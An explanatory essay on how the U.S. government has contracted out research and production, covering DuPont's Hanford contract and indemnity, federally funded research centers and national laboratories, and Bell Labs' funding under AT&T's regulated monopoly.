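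Indemnity was the most valuable term for DuPont. The Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985) quotes the letter contract, in which the government promised to protect the company against loss, injury claims and damage "of any kind and for any cause whatsoever" arising from the work. DuPont could not buy ordinary insurance, because an insurer would have had to share the risk with other insurers, and each would have needed to know the secret. Groves thought that no insurer could have written the policy even with full knowledge, since nobody knew how likely an accident was, how far the damage would spread or when injuries would appear.

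He was thinking of the workers who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, who showed no effects for years and then fell ill from the radium in the paint. The government therefore set up a fund for smaller claims and put it under DuPont's control so that money would still be available many years later, though the government had to approve each payment.

DuPont also wanted proof that the promise was valid. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, described the arrangement in a letter to President Roosevelt in March 1943. Roosevelt initialled his approval, and DuPont got a photographic copy. DuPont also wanted paperwork showing that the Army had general authority to sign contracts. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3*, Nichols, who ran the project's administrative district under Groves, says these requests led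 the Army to look into its own powers: "We operated for two years without ever finding out what authority we had." The War Department formally delegated the necessary authority in April 1944 and backdated it to September 1942.

The last term was DuPont's exit after the war. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, made clear from the start that it did not intend to stay in atomic weapons. This limited how long DuPont would have to lend out its scarce engineers and supported the claim that it was not trying to build a business out of the bomb.

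### Who decided what

According to the official history, DuPont insisted on "complete control", and it had that control over the management of the work. But under the arrangement described in the 1943 memorandum, DuPont only recommended the equipment and design. The University of Chicago had to agree to every major technical decision, and the government then accepted or rejected the result. The government also chose the site and supplied the uranium.

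In deciding how many piles to build, for example, DuPont supplied the figures and the Army judged how long the country could wait for plutonium. The first plan was for four piles, with an estimated output of 600 grams of plutonium a day. The Army then told DuPont that it needed plutonium in lots of 15 to 18 kilograms, and that its main concern was how soon each lot would be ready. DuPont drew up a forecast for one, two, three and four piles, and the Army's contracting officer chose three. At the expected 450 grams a day, three piles would produce a lot every 33 to 40 days, compared with every 25 to 30 days for four.

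DuPont delivered the plutonium to the government at the plant, and the government was responsible for it from then on. The company put on record that it did not know whether plutonium would work as a weapon and had no opinion on the matter. Few of its employees could have formed an opinion, because under the Army's secrecy rules engineers and supervisors learned what they had to do but not why, and construction workers did not know what they were building. The three parties acknowledged that this secrecy slowed the work and lowered its quality.

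### The extra fuel channels

DuPont's authority over engineering mattered most in the design of the reactor. The company increased the number of fuel channels from about 1,500 in the physicists' design to 2,004. One of the men who proposed the change recalled, in an account at the Nuclear Museum, that they thought the original design was very likely to fall short of its planned power of 250 megawatts. The change came just in time, because the shield blocks through which the fuel would pass were about to leave for Hanford.

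A pile runs only if each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 neutrons produce 102. The reaction can grow, and the operators hold it steady with rods that absorb the surplus. If an impurity captures four of the 102, only 98 remain, and the reaction dies out over the following generations. Adding fuel channels enlarges the active part of the pile, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through its surface. If the extra fuel raises the 102 to 107, the same impurity leaves 103 and the pile keeps running.

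Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had led the Chicago experiment, loaded the first uranium into the first Hanford reactor on 13 September 1944. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that just after midnight on 27 September, the reactor began to run at a higher power than any before it, though far below its design capacity. Its power then fell until the reaction stopped. After a pause, the reaction restarted by itself, then stopped again.

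John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, compared the timing of the stops with the known lifetimes of radioactive elements. He concluded that the reaction was producing iodine, which turned into xenon-135, and that the xenon was absorbing the neutrons. When the pile stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume. DuPont solved the problem by loading the spare channels until the pile produced enough neutrons to overwhelm the xenon. The pile settled at about 1,950 loaded channels, according to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, which used nearly the whole margin. The first batch of irradiated uranium came out on Christmas Day.

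Accounts agree that DuPont had the authority to insist on a safety margin, and that it did so while some scientists complained of excessive caution. They differ on who deserves the credit. In the usual telling, cautious engineers saved overconfident physicists. DuPont's staff enjoyed this version, and one of them wrote a comic poem, which the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* reproduces, in which the engineer George Graves roars "Dammit, give it stuff to spare". In the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves calls part of the story a myth. He recalls that the Chicago group itself asked for more tubes in a late change, and that DuPont insisted on keeping a ten percent safety margin on top. Other accounts credit Wheeler, a physicist, or the DuPont engineer Hood Worthington, who is said to have followed ordinary practice in chemical engineering.

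A year before the start-up, DuPont, the university and the government had written that by-products might "poison" the pile, although they did not know which by-product would do so or how strongly. The contract made it easy to act on this vague worry because the government paid for the 504 extra channels.

### Leaving, and coming back

In September 1945, within weeks of the Japanese surrender, DuPont asked Groves to find another operator. It promised to stay only until 31 October 1946. Groves called the decision "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint". Secretary of War Robert Patterson pleaded with Carpenter, who politely declined.

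General Electric took over the government-owned works, so production did not have to stop. Groves and Patterson had tried to keep DuPont's organisation, with its experience of making the parts work together, but the government could not retain it.

In May 1950, less than four years after DuPont left Hanford, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the Manhattan Project, asked the company to consider building new reactors for the hydrogen bomb programme at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, now DuPont's president, wanted full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first period of operation. He also wanted a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was vital to national security. The government again paid all costs and took all patents and discoveries. The fee was another dollar according to TIME, or a dollar a year according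 to Hagley.

At the same time, the government was suing DuPont in three antitrust cases that aimed to break the company up. It needed DuPont's size for Savannah River but objected to that size in the civilian economy. Being indispensable to the bomb programme evidently did not protect the company from the Justice Department. DuPont stayed at Savannah River much longer than it had at Hanford, operating the plant until April 1989.

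### Who could ask questions

Nichols recalled that until 1945 only three representatives and three senators knew what Hanford was for. The funding was part of the War Department's much larger budget, under headings such as "Expediting Production". When Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into war spending, began to look into the project, Roosevelt asked him to stop.

The arrangement came under strain in the spring of 1945, when the Army was asking for another $600 million or $800 million (Nichols could not remember which) and some members of Congress questioned the appropriations. As a compromise, members of the subcommittee on military spending visited Oak Ridge and held a secret hearing, long after most of the important decisions had been made.

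Inside the government there were more checks. Auditors examined the contract closely enough to object to 33 cents. Groves had to approve any contract above $5 million, and in the programme for shaping Hanford's uranium fuel, a government officer had to approve orders of $2,000 or more. But all these people worked for the executive branch. They could find out whether DuPont had charged for something it had not bought. Others were responsible for asking whether the country should be building the plant and whether people nearby were safe, but most of them did not know there was anything to ask about.

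Indemnity removed another possible inspector, the insurer, who can ask for changes to a dangerous plant or charge more if the precautions look weak. At Hanford the government took on the insurer's risk while also pressing for speed. There is little sign that indemnity made DuPont careless, and the fuel channels suggest it was careful. Outsiders still had to rely on the company's habits and the Army's judgement.

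Nichols doubted that anyone could hide a project of such size in peacetime, and said "you should not be permitted to."

### The bill for later generations

The people who built Hanford expected to need storage for 25 million gallons of radioactive liquid for each year of full operation, and wrote that the liquid would have to stay there indefinitely. They also knew that dissolving the uranium would send radioactive gas up the stacks, and planned to dilute the gas and monitor the wind.

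The plants nevertheless released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s, which settled on pastures and reached people through milk. The public learned the scale of the releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department opened thousands of pages of old records. Starting in 1990, thousands of people who had lived downwind sued DuPont, General Electric and other former operators, many over thyroid disease. The litigation lasted about 25 years and ended mostly in dismissals and settlements. Because of the wartime indemnity, taxpayers were responsible for the companies' costs.

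The government's promise of indemnity also extended beyond Hanford. Private metalworking shops in several states had shaped uranium for DuPont and the University of Chicago, often at weekends and sometimes without learning what the metal was. In 1985 the Aerospace Corporation advised the Energy Department that it had authority to clean up such sites, partly because the shops had depended on the government's agents for any knowledge of the hazards, and partly because Aerospace read the indemnity in the main contracts as covering subcontractors. DuPont's main contract only implied that coverage.

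Hanford kept making plutonium for the government for about four decades after DuPont left, so most of the waste dates from after its tenure. The government pays for the cleanup regardless of which contractor produced the waste. The work is expected to take decades more, and official estimates put the remaining cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, many times what the wartime plant cost to build.

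In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress extended to the nuclear industry the kind of indemnity that Groves had offered a reluctant DuPont during the war. Electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection against liability for a catastrophic accident, and private insurers would cover only part of the risk. The act required operators of large reactors to carry as much insurance as they could get, at first $60 million, and promised up to $500 million of federal money above that. It capped liability for a single accident at the sum of the two. The act also allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to indemnify its own contractors. Unlike DuPont at Hanford, some of the protected companies were building reactors for profit.

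DuPont had accepted the indemnity and a fee of one dollar, and it took no patents. It could afford those terms because it made its money from nylon, paint and explosives, and it gained nothing if the country built more bombs. The Army could therefore decide what the plutonium was for without a supplier pressing for more sales. The arrangement also meant that the government could not count on keeping DuPont after the war, and that only taxpayers would pay for whatever went wrong.

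## How do federally funded research centers and national laboratories work?

DuPont left Hanford soon after the war ended. The government needed scientists and engineers who would stay for decades for the Cold War, but civil service pay and rules made them hard to hire. So it kept several of its wartime contract laboratories and funded new private organisations to work alongside them. These became the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which now include nearly all the national laboratories.

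### From wartime teams to permanent centers

Many of the early centers grew out of university groups. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, traces Lincoln Laboratory to the wartime Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which worked on radar. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's sites in 1947, it kept contractors in charge. The University of California continued to run Los Alamos, the University of Chicago ran Argonne, the successor to its Metallurgical Laboratory, and AT&T took over Sandia in 1949.

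RAND began in 1946, when the Army Air Forces paid Douglas Aircraft to do long-range research on air warfare under the name Project RAND, short for "research and development". Its first report examined whether a satellite could be built. RAND's researchers were advising the Air Force on future weapons while working for a company that hoped to build them, which gave rival manufacturers good reason to distrust the advice. In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. MITRE, a nonprofit that operates federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), counts RAND as the first such center in its primer *FFRDCs*.

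The Air Force faced the same conflict with its ballistic missiles. In 1954, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that the usual prime contractor could not deliver them as fast as the Air Force wanted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961), the Air Force instead hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do the systems engineering, which means making separately built parts work together. If an engine comes out too heavy, for instance, the systems engineer has to decide whether the engine maker must lighten it or another contractor must give up some weight, and that decision determines which company bears the expense.

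To keep these decisions impartial, the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making the hardware. But the company's largest shareholder, Thompson Products, was a manufacturer that hoped to use it to enter new fields. The other contractors had to share their technical data with a firm they expected to compete with later. In 1958 the missile group became a separate subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, which still had to earn a return for its owner.

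A House committee praised the company for getting the Atlas and Thor missiles ready in record time, but concluded in 1959 that the subsidiary had to become a nonprofit to keep working for the Air Force. Instead, the Air Force set up a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in 1960. By fiscal 1994, Aerospace had about 3,600 staff and a budget of $379 million, and Lincoln Laboratory had 2,300 staff and $328 million. According to MITRE, the number of federally funded research centers across the government peaked at 74 in 1969 and has since fallen to about 42.

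### The rules, from founding to closure

For decades, each agency set its own terms for its centers. Even ownership of a center's buildings was usually settled case by case. The White House's procurement policy office issued a common policy in 1984, which was added to the FAR, the federal purchasing rulebook, in 1990.

The government has been rewriting the FAR since April 2025, and agencies already use the new text through temporary exceptions called class deviations. In June 2026, the White House budget office announced the first of three sets of proposed rules to make the rewrite permanent (OMB, 2026). According to PRIA's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying*, the proposal covering research contracting was open for comment until 19 October.

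Officials have described the revised FAR Part 35's effect on FFRDCs differently. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, told General Services Administration staff that the policies were "retained with plain language improvements". Stevenson, in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo also titled *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, mentions "two major changes" in contracting with these centers. Schwabe's side-by-side comparison, *FAR Part 35* (2025), supports Koses's description on most points, but at least one duty has weakened. The old text made the sponsor responsible for keeping work from other agencies within the center's purpose. The new text still requires such work to fit that purpose, but no longer makes the sponsor responsible for ensuring that it does.

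Under the new Part 35, published as *FAR Overhaul*, a center goes through these steps:

1. The agency verifies that existing sources, including ordinary contractors, cannot effectively meet a special research or development need.
2. It publishes its plan at least 90 days before the contract action, invites comments and notifies the White House science office. The head of the agency must approve. Before spending Defense Department money on a new center, the agency must also send Congress a report and wait 60 days.
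3. It makes sure that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work.
4. The agency and the center sign a sponsoring agreement for at most five years. It states the center's purpose, what happens to any reserves, who owns the buildings and equipment if the relationship ends, and whether the center may work for anyone else.
5. Before each renewal, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the center, whether another source could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective, competent and cost-effective.
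6. A sponsor that no longer needs the center offers it to other agencies. If none takes it over, the center must be phased out.

The proposed National AI Laboratory would have to follow the same route if it became an FFRDC, unless Congress set other terms.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) gets privileges that ordinary contractors lack. It can see sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary information, use federal facilities, and work closely with federal employees. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency. It may not compete with private firms for federal contracts, except for contracts to operate an FFRDC, and it may not manufacture in quantity unless a law allows it.

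A center's privileges depend on the restrictions it accepts. Suppose two companies offer the Air Force rival radars and a center evaluates both designs. Each company has to show the center things it would never show its competitor, which it can accept more easily if the center will never sell a radar. The same restriction also lets the center help an agency evaluate bids, draft policy and assess contractors' performance, tasks that come close to functions only federal employees may perform.

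The ban on competing applies to the center but not to its parent company or sister companies. An industrial firm may therefore run a center as a separate unit and keep bidding for other federal work, as Lockheed Martin did while it managed Sandia. The Pentagon, however, allows only nonprofits to operate its centers, according to MITRE.

### What a management and operating contract adds

The Genesis Mission relies on the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Sixteen of them are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

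The 16 also work under management and operating contracts, the modern form of the government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement at wartime Hanford. The new Part 17, also published as *FAR Overhaul*, defines such a contract as one to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled facility that mainly serves a major federal programme. The wording is close to that of *Subpart 17.6* (2026), the version in the March 2026 edition of the FAR.

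An organisation can be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) without having a management and operating contract, and vice versa. FFRDC status governs the center's independence and its outside work, while the contract governs how a company or university runs a government site.

| Organisation | Operator | Site | FFRDC? | Management and operating contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
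| RAND's Project Air Force | RAND, a nonprofit | RAND's own offices | Yes | No |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Largely on government land | Yes | No |
| Los Alamos | A company formed by Battelle and two university systems | Government-owned | Yes | Yes |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Federal employees | Government-owned | No | No |

The contract must give the government "broad and continuing rights" to take part in technical and managerial decisions. It cannot let the contractor make basic policy or supervise federal staff. The agency must review the contract at least every five years, but according to the rules, the government often has little ability to create competition or replace the operator. Officials considering a change must weigh the expected improvement against the disruption to safety and national defense, and consider whether anyone qualified is likely to bid.

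### The Bell Report

A right to intervene in technical decisions is of little use to an agency whose staff cannot understand the technical arguments. This was the central concern of a report that a group led by budget director David Bell gave President Kennedy in April 1962. Kennedy had ordered the review in 1961, as members of Congress complained about the growing use of contractors to manage research.

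The Bell Report accepted that the government would keep buying most of its research from outside. But it argued that federal officials had to decide which work to do, choose who would do it and judge the results, because they, unlike contractors, answered to the President and Congress. An official who knows only what contractors report cannot tell a sound proposal from a bad one. Hiring a second contractor to check the first doesn't solve the problem, since someone in the government still has to decide which is right.

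Bell's group also saw that this competence is hard to maintain, because good scientists lose their skills or leave if they only read other people's reports. The group therefore wanted higher federal pay for scientists and more demanding research in the government's own laboratories. Later in 1962, Congress adopted the principle that federal pay should be comparable with private pay. The requirement that an agency have its own expertise before it sets up a center follows the same reasoning, although the FAR does not specify how many experts the agency needs or how to test their ability.

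### Pay, fees and growth

Congress first objected to the centers' salaries. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee complained that taxpayers were paying the staff of nonprofit centers more than civil servants, and called many of the contracts a "subterfuge" to get around federal pay scales. It wanted to cut Aerospace's budget for fiscal 1962 from $35.2 million to $30.2 million. The committee also noted that the government's payroll had not shrunk as the centers grew.

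The Air Force replied that Aerospace had to recruit from industry and therefore match its pay. Air Force general counsel Max Golden pointed out that nobody asked other private contractors to follow federal pay scales. Competition with industry explains the salaries of engineers whom a missile maker would also have hired, but it is a less convincing reason for the salaries of staff without industry offers. It also leaves open whether the government would do better to raise its own pay, as Bell's group recommended.

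In 1965 a House Armed Services subcommittee under Porter Hardy held hearings on the Aerospace Corporation's finances. Members asked why the company needed a fee when the government already repaid its costs and it had no shareholders. They criticised the company for using the fee on things the Air Force would not have paid for directly, and they faulted the Air Force for loose supervision.

Defenders of the fee answered that even a nonprofit needs working capital, has some legitimate costs that federal rules do not allow it to charge, and may want to do a little research that no sponsor has ordered. These are good arguments for a modest fee, but they do not justify every use of it. The current rules address part of the criticism by requiring a plan for any retained earnings. The GAO was still questioning Aerospace's use of its fee in 1995.

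Congress also limited the centers' size. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in the mid-1990s an annual ceiling limited the total defense money the Pentagon's centers could receive, and officials divided that total among them. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had its own cap of 250 technical staff. Other limits are set in staff-years, each a year's work by one person. Without a cap, an agency might send work to its center just to avoid holding a competition.

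A cap takes no account of need. An agency that has used up its staff-years by July must postpone further work or give it to a company that may have an interest in the answer. MITRE, which would benefit from higher limits, describes the caps as a way to make sponsors decide what matters most. That description is fair if the caps are set at roughly the right level, but there is no obvious way to calculate that level.

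The 1995 study also reported a more basic objection. Critics called the Pentagon's study centers "dinosaurs" because universities had come to teach, and consulting firms to sell, methods that few others knew when the first centers began using them. Supporters replied that a center keeps its experts between contracts and builds up knowledge of a subject over decades, while a firm may have to disband a team when its funding ends. A center can also combine secret information from several companies. The second advantage is stronger, because a consulting firm can retain experts if someone pays it to, but it cannot easily promise those companies that it will never work for a competitor.

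Sponsors seldom close a center outright. More than 70 defense centers existed at some point between the start of the Second World War and 1991. The number operating at once peaked at 43 in 1972 and had fallen to ten by 1995. When the Pentagon gave up a center, it usually withdrew the FFRDC status and let the organization carry on. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, for example, lost that status but still works for the military.

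A review can have consequences even if nobody loses a job, because a center that loses its status also loses its special protection and may have to compete for work. Defense sponsors did withdraw the status, as the fall from 43 centers to ten shows, but that doesn't establish that they withdrew it from the right ones. The sponsor conducts the review, and its staff may have come to depend on the center they are judging.

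### Los Alamos under three operators

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006 without having to compete for the contract. In its last years there, it could earn a fee of at most about $8 million a year, on a laboratory budget of roughly $2 billion, and it described the work as a public service. The laboratory's scientists valued the university connection, which helped with recruitment and gave them some distance from the weapons bureaucracy.

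Around 2000, a series of failures at Los Alamos eroded the government's confidence in the University of California, which ran the laboratory. In 1999 the laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist, during an espionage investigation. The case exposed weak computer security, though it largely collapsed and Lee pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling secret data. The next year two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information went missing and were later found behind a copier. In 2002 the laboratory faced allegations of purchase-card fraud and fired two investigators who had been looking into theft. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the university would have to compete for the contract when it expired in 2005.

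In July 2004, before the competition, the director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory. Two computer disks with secret data appeared to be missing, and a laser had injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Someone had made labels for them, and the labels were counted in the inventory as disks. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to about $370 million.

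In December 2005 the Energy Department chose Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit company owned by the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies. It took over in June 2006 and could earn up to about $79 million a year, roughly ten times the old fee. Much of the money depended on the government's rating of its performance. Officials hoped that industrial managers with a financial stake would improve safety and security.

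The results at Los Alamos were disappointing. In October 2006 police on a drug call found classified documents from the laboratory in a trailer home. In 2013 the laboratory halted most work in its main plutonium building because of weaknesses in its rules for preventing an accidental nuclear chain reaction. In February 2014 a drum of its waste burst in an underground repository in southern New Mexico. Workers had packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, and the mixture had heated up. The repository stayed closed for almost three years.

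The government cut the company's fee for 2014 by about 90 percent, to $6.25 million, and later decided not to extend the contract. The penalty was heavy for the company but far smaller than the hundreds of millions of dollars the government spent on recovery. Cutting a performance fee can recover no more than the fee itself, so taxpayers paid the rest, as at Hanford.

Triad National Security won the next competition to run Los Alamos in June 2018 and took over that November. Its members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, so the laboratory returned to nonprofit management, and the government offered a smaller fee. The problems continued under Triad. In 2023 the government cited it for nuclear safety violations in 2021, including a flood and a breach of the limits on how much plutonium could be kept in one place.

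The evidence that profit caused the trouble after 2006 is weak. The University of California was part of all three operators, most employees kept their jobs, the plutonium building dates from the 1970s, and failures occurred under each operator. The history is better evidence that a higher fee could not by itself make a difficult site safe. It also shows that the government could replace the operator twice while the buildings, the weapons designs and nearly all the staff stayed in place.

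### A center with one main customer

The FFRDC model gives the government much more control than it has over an ordinary supplier. The sponsor sets the mission, sees the accounts, may take part in technical decisions at the laboratories, and can end the relationship without losing any plant it owns. The center can give impartial advice about companies because it has no products of its own to sell. Ramo-Wooldridge had the necessary skill but could not convincingly promise impartiality while its owner wanted to build missiles.

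A center that sells nothing else also depends on its sponsor for most of its income, so it may hesitate to criticise the sponsor's plans. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a center's distance from its sponsor at least as important as its distance from industry, and noted that some centers were deliberately placed far from their sponsors' offices. Still, in the 1950s the centers' strategic studies drew public attention by disagreeing with established military policy, though no more than one percent of the centers' staff worked on such studies. Long contracts and stable funding make such disagreement easier, but the sponsor decides on both.

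## What did the public get from Bell Labs under a regulated monopoly?

Telephone subscribers paid for most of the civilian research at Bell Labs, whereas taxpayers paid for Hanford and still pay for the federally funded centers. Bell Labs researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954. The government did not choose these projects or own the results, and it spent decades arguing with AT&T, the laboratory's parent company, over who else could use them.

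### One company from the laboratory to the telephone

AT&T and its subsidiaries were known as the Bell System. *Western Electric and the Bell System* (Iardella, 1964), a handbook for the group's new managers, describes how the system was organized. By then 23 local operating companies, most of them majority-owned by AT&T, served subscribers. AT&T's Long Lines Department connected their networks, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs designed it. AT&T owned 99.82 percent of Western Electric, and the two companies owned Bell Labs jointly.

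The Bell System had few competitors in telephone service or equipment. In 1956 it owned or controlled 98 percent of long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment.

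Telephone subscribers ultimately paid for Bell Labs' fundamental research and product development, while federal contracts paid for its military work. Each operating company paid AT&T one percent of its revenue under a "license contract", a name dating from when local companies licensed Bell's patents. AT&T spent part of this money on fundamental research. Western Electric paid for the development of particular products and recovered the cost through its equipment prices.

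When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would prove useful for telephones, so the lab's first head of research listed physiology, psychology and meteorology among his department's fields, along with physics, chemistry and mathematics. Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers, and 15,000 by 1965.

State commissions regulated the price of calls within a state, except in Texas, where cities did. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated calls between states. Neither set Western Electric's prices directly. A commission that thought a switchboard too expensive could only stop the operating company from passing the full price on to its subscribers.

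### How a telephone bill paid for research

The commissions used rate-of-return regulation. In its purest form, as City, University of London's *The Averch-Johnson Effect* explains, the regulator takes the company's observed costs, adds an appropriate return on its capital, and sets prices to cover the total. The calculation is:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

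The rate base is the value of a company's plant after depreciation. In the invented example below, a telephone company has one million subscribers, a rate base of $200 million and an allowed return of 8 percent. The second column shows what happens if the company doubles its research spending. The third shows what happens if it leaves research spending unchanged but replaces operators whose wages total $5 million a year with a $60 million automatic exchange that will last 30 years.

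| | At the start | Research doubled | Exchange bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs without research | $73 million | $73 million | $68 million |
| Research | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Depreciation | $10 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Return of 8 percent | $16 million | $16 million | $20.8 million |
| Allowed revenue | $100 million | $101 million | $101.8 million |
| Yearly bill per subscriber | $100 | $101 | $101.80 |

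If the regulator approves the expense, doubling the research budget costs each subscriber a dollar a year and neither lowers nor raises the shareholders' profit. A regulated company can therefore afford long-term research, but it needs some other reason to do it, such as cheaper equipment or a better network.

If investors would accept a 6 percent return, the company needs $3.6 million in the first year to pay for the $60 million of capital in the exchange. The regulator allows it $4.8 million, so its shareholders gain $1.2 million. Yet the exchange costs more than the operators, at $5.6 million for capital and depreciation compared with $5 million.

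Kowalewski (1987), in *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, credits the economists Averch and Johnson with first describing this temptation to overinvest in capital, in 1962. According to Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)*, it arises only when the allowed return exceeds the company's cost of capital. The City, University of London notes say that much empirical work has questioned whether the effect matters in practice. One reason for doubt is that regulators review prices only periodically, and between reviews a company keeps whatever it saves. Still, estimates from the Bell System's figures for 1947 to 1976 suggest substantial overinvestment in capital.

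A company with both regulated and unregulated businesses can also move costs between them. Suppose a telephone division and a computer division each use half of a laboratory that costs $10 million, but the company charges $9 million to the telephone division. Telephone subscribers pay $4 million too much, and the computer division can undercut rivals that pay for their own research. A regulator would struggle to prove the overcharge, because nobody can say exactly how much of a physicist's work on semiconductors belongs to telephony.

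AT&T had a similar opportunity when it bought equipment from Western Electric. If Western Electric charged $12 million for a switch worth $10 million, it kept the extra $2 million, and the operating company also earned a return on the inflated price. Some evidence suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* reports that California's regulator found Western Electric's prices 45 percent below the average of independent manufacturers. But the independents shared less than a tenth of the market and produced in smaller quantities, so the comparison does not show what several large competitors would have charged.

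### The terms of the monopoly

AT&T's position rested on a series of bargains with the government. After its basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies were founded. AT&T bought many of them, along with control of the telegraph company Western Union, until the Justice Department threatened an antitrust case. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the Attorney General promising that the company would sell its telegraph shares, stop buying competing telephone companies and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. This letter became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

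It left AT&T's network intact and made it more useful, since customers of independent companies could now call AT&T's customers. In 1921 Congress let AT&T buy competitors again with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had supervised interstate telephone rates since 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 gave that job to the new FCC.

In one of its first investigations, the FCC found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of them. The investigation's counsel, Holmes Baldridge, later joined the Justice Department and pressed it to act. On 14 January 1949 the department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolising telephone equipment. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also asked the court to make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding and license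 its patents to anyone for a reasonable royalty.

AT&T also controlled what subscribers could attach to their telephones. Since 1911 its published terms of service had banned any attachment that AT&T had not supplied or authorised. The makers of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, complained to the FCC in 1948. AT&T argued that the cup distorted speech and so harmed the person at the other end of the line. The FCC sided with AT&T, but an appeals court overturned the decision in November 1956, noting that a subscriber could get the same effect with a cupped hand.

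### Sandia and the Pentagon's plea

While the Justice Department was trying to break up AT&T, other parts of the government were giving it more work. Bell Labs had worked on about a thousand military projects during the Second World War, including radar, tank radios and message-scrambling machines. After the war, Bell Labs and Western Electric developed and built the Nike anti-aircraft missiles. Western Electric later received a major contract for SAGE, a network of computers and radars designed to direct North America's defense against Soviet bombers.

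In May 1949, four months after the suit began, President Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that turned nuclear designs from Los Alamos into usable weapons. The University of California no longer wanted to run it. Western Electric set up a subsidiary, which took over that November. As at Hanford, the government owned the site and reimbursed AT&T's costs, and AT&T took no profit or fee. AT&T ran Sandia until 1993, nine years after its own break-up, when Martin Marietta replaced it.

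In AT&T's early years at Sandia, the arrangement helped the company politically in a way a fee could not. History of Computer Communications lists Sandia, along with missiles and SAGE, among the reasons AT&T became indispensable to the Pentagon.

AT&T used this standing in the antitrust case. In early 1952, with the Pentagon's support, it obtained a freeze on the proceedings because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office the next year, AT&T lobbied for dismissal. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from the Bell System would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Brownell invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T sent a list in June 1954. In December 1955 the Justice Department said it was ready to consider a settlement of that general kind.

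The two sides settled in a consent decree, a court-approved agreement, on 24 January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents without royalties, and later ones for a reasonable royalty. It also had to stay out of every business except regulated communications and government work. This restriction addressed the shifting of costs between businesses by leaving AT&T with hardly any unregulated business to shift them to.

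Stanley Barnes, who headed the department's antitrust division, thought that confining AT&T to a regulated industry was enough to keep it from charging excessive prices or excluding other suppliers. But in 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

### What happened when the patents became free

The decree released 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. Watzinger, Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer used this release to test whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so they counted how often other companies cited Bell's patents before and after the decree.

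Citations to Bell patents might have risen anyway, because electronics was growing quickly. The economists therefore compared each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and technology class that other inventors had cited equally often up to 1949. They used only patents published before the 1949 lawsuit, so AT&T could not have changed what it patented in response to the case. This gave them 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others.

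Bell's patents and the comparison patents received similar numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954, but Bell's received more from 1955 to 1960. In that later period, every 100 Bell patents received 13.5 citations a year from other companies, about 17 percent more than the estimated 11.5 they would have received without the decree.

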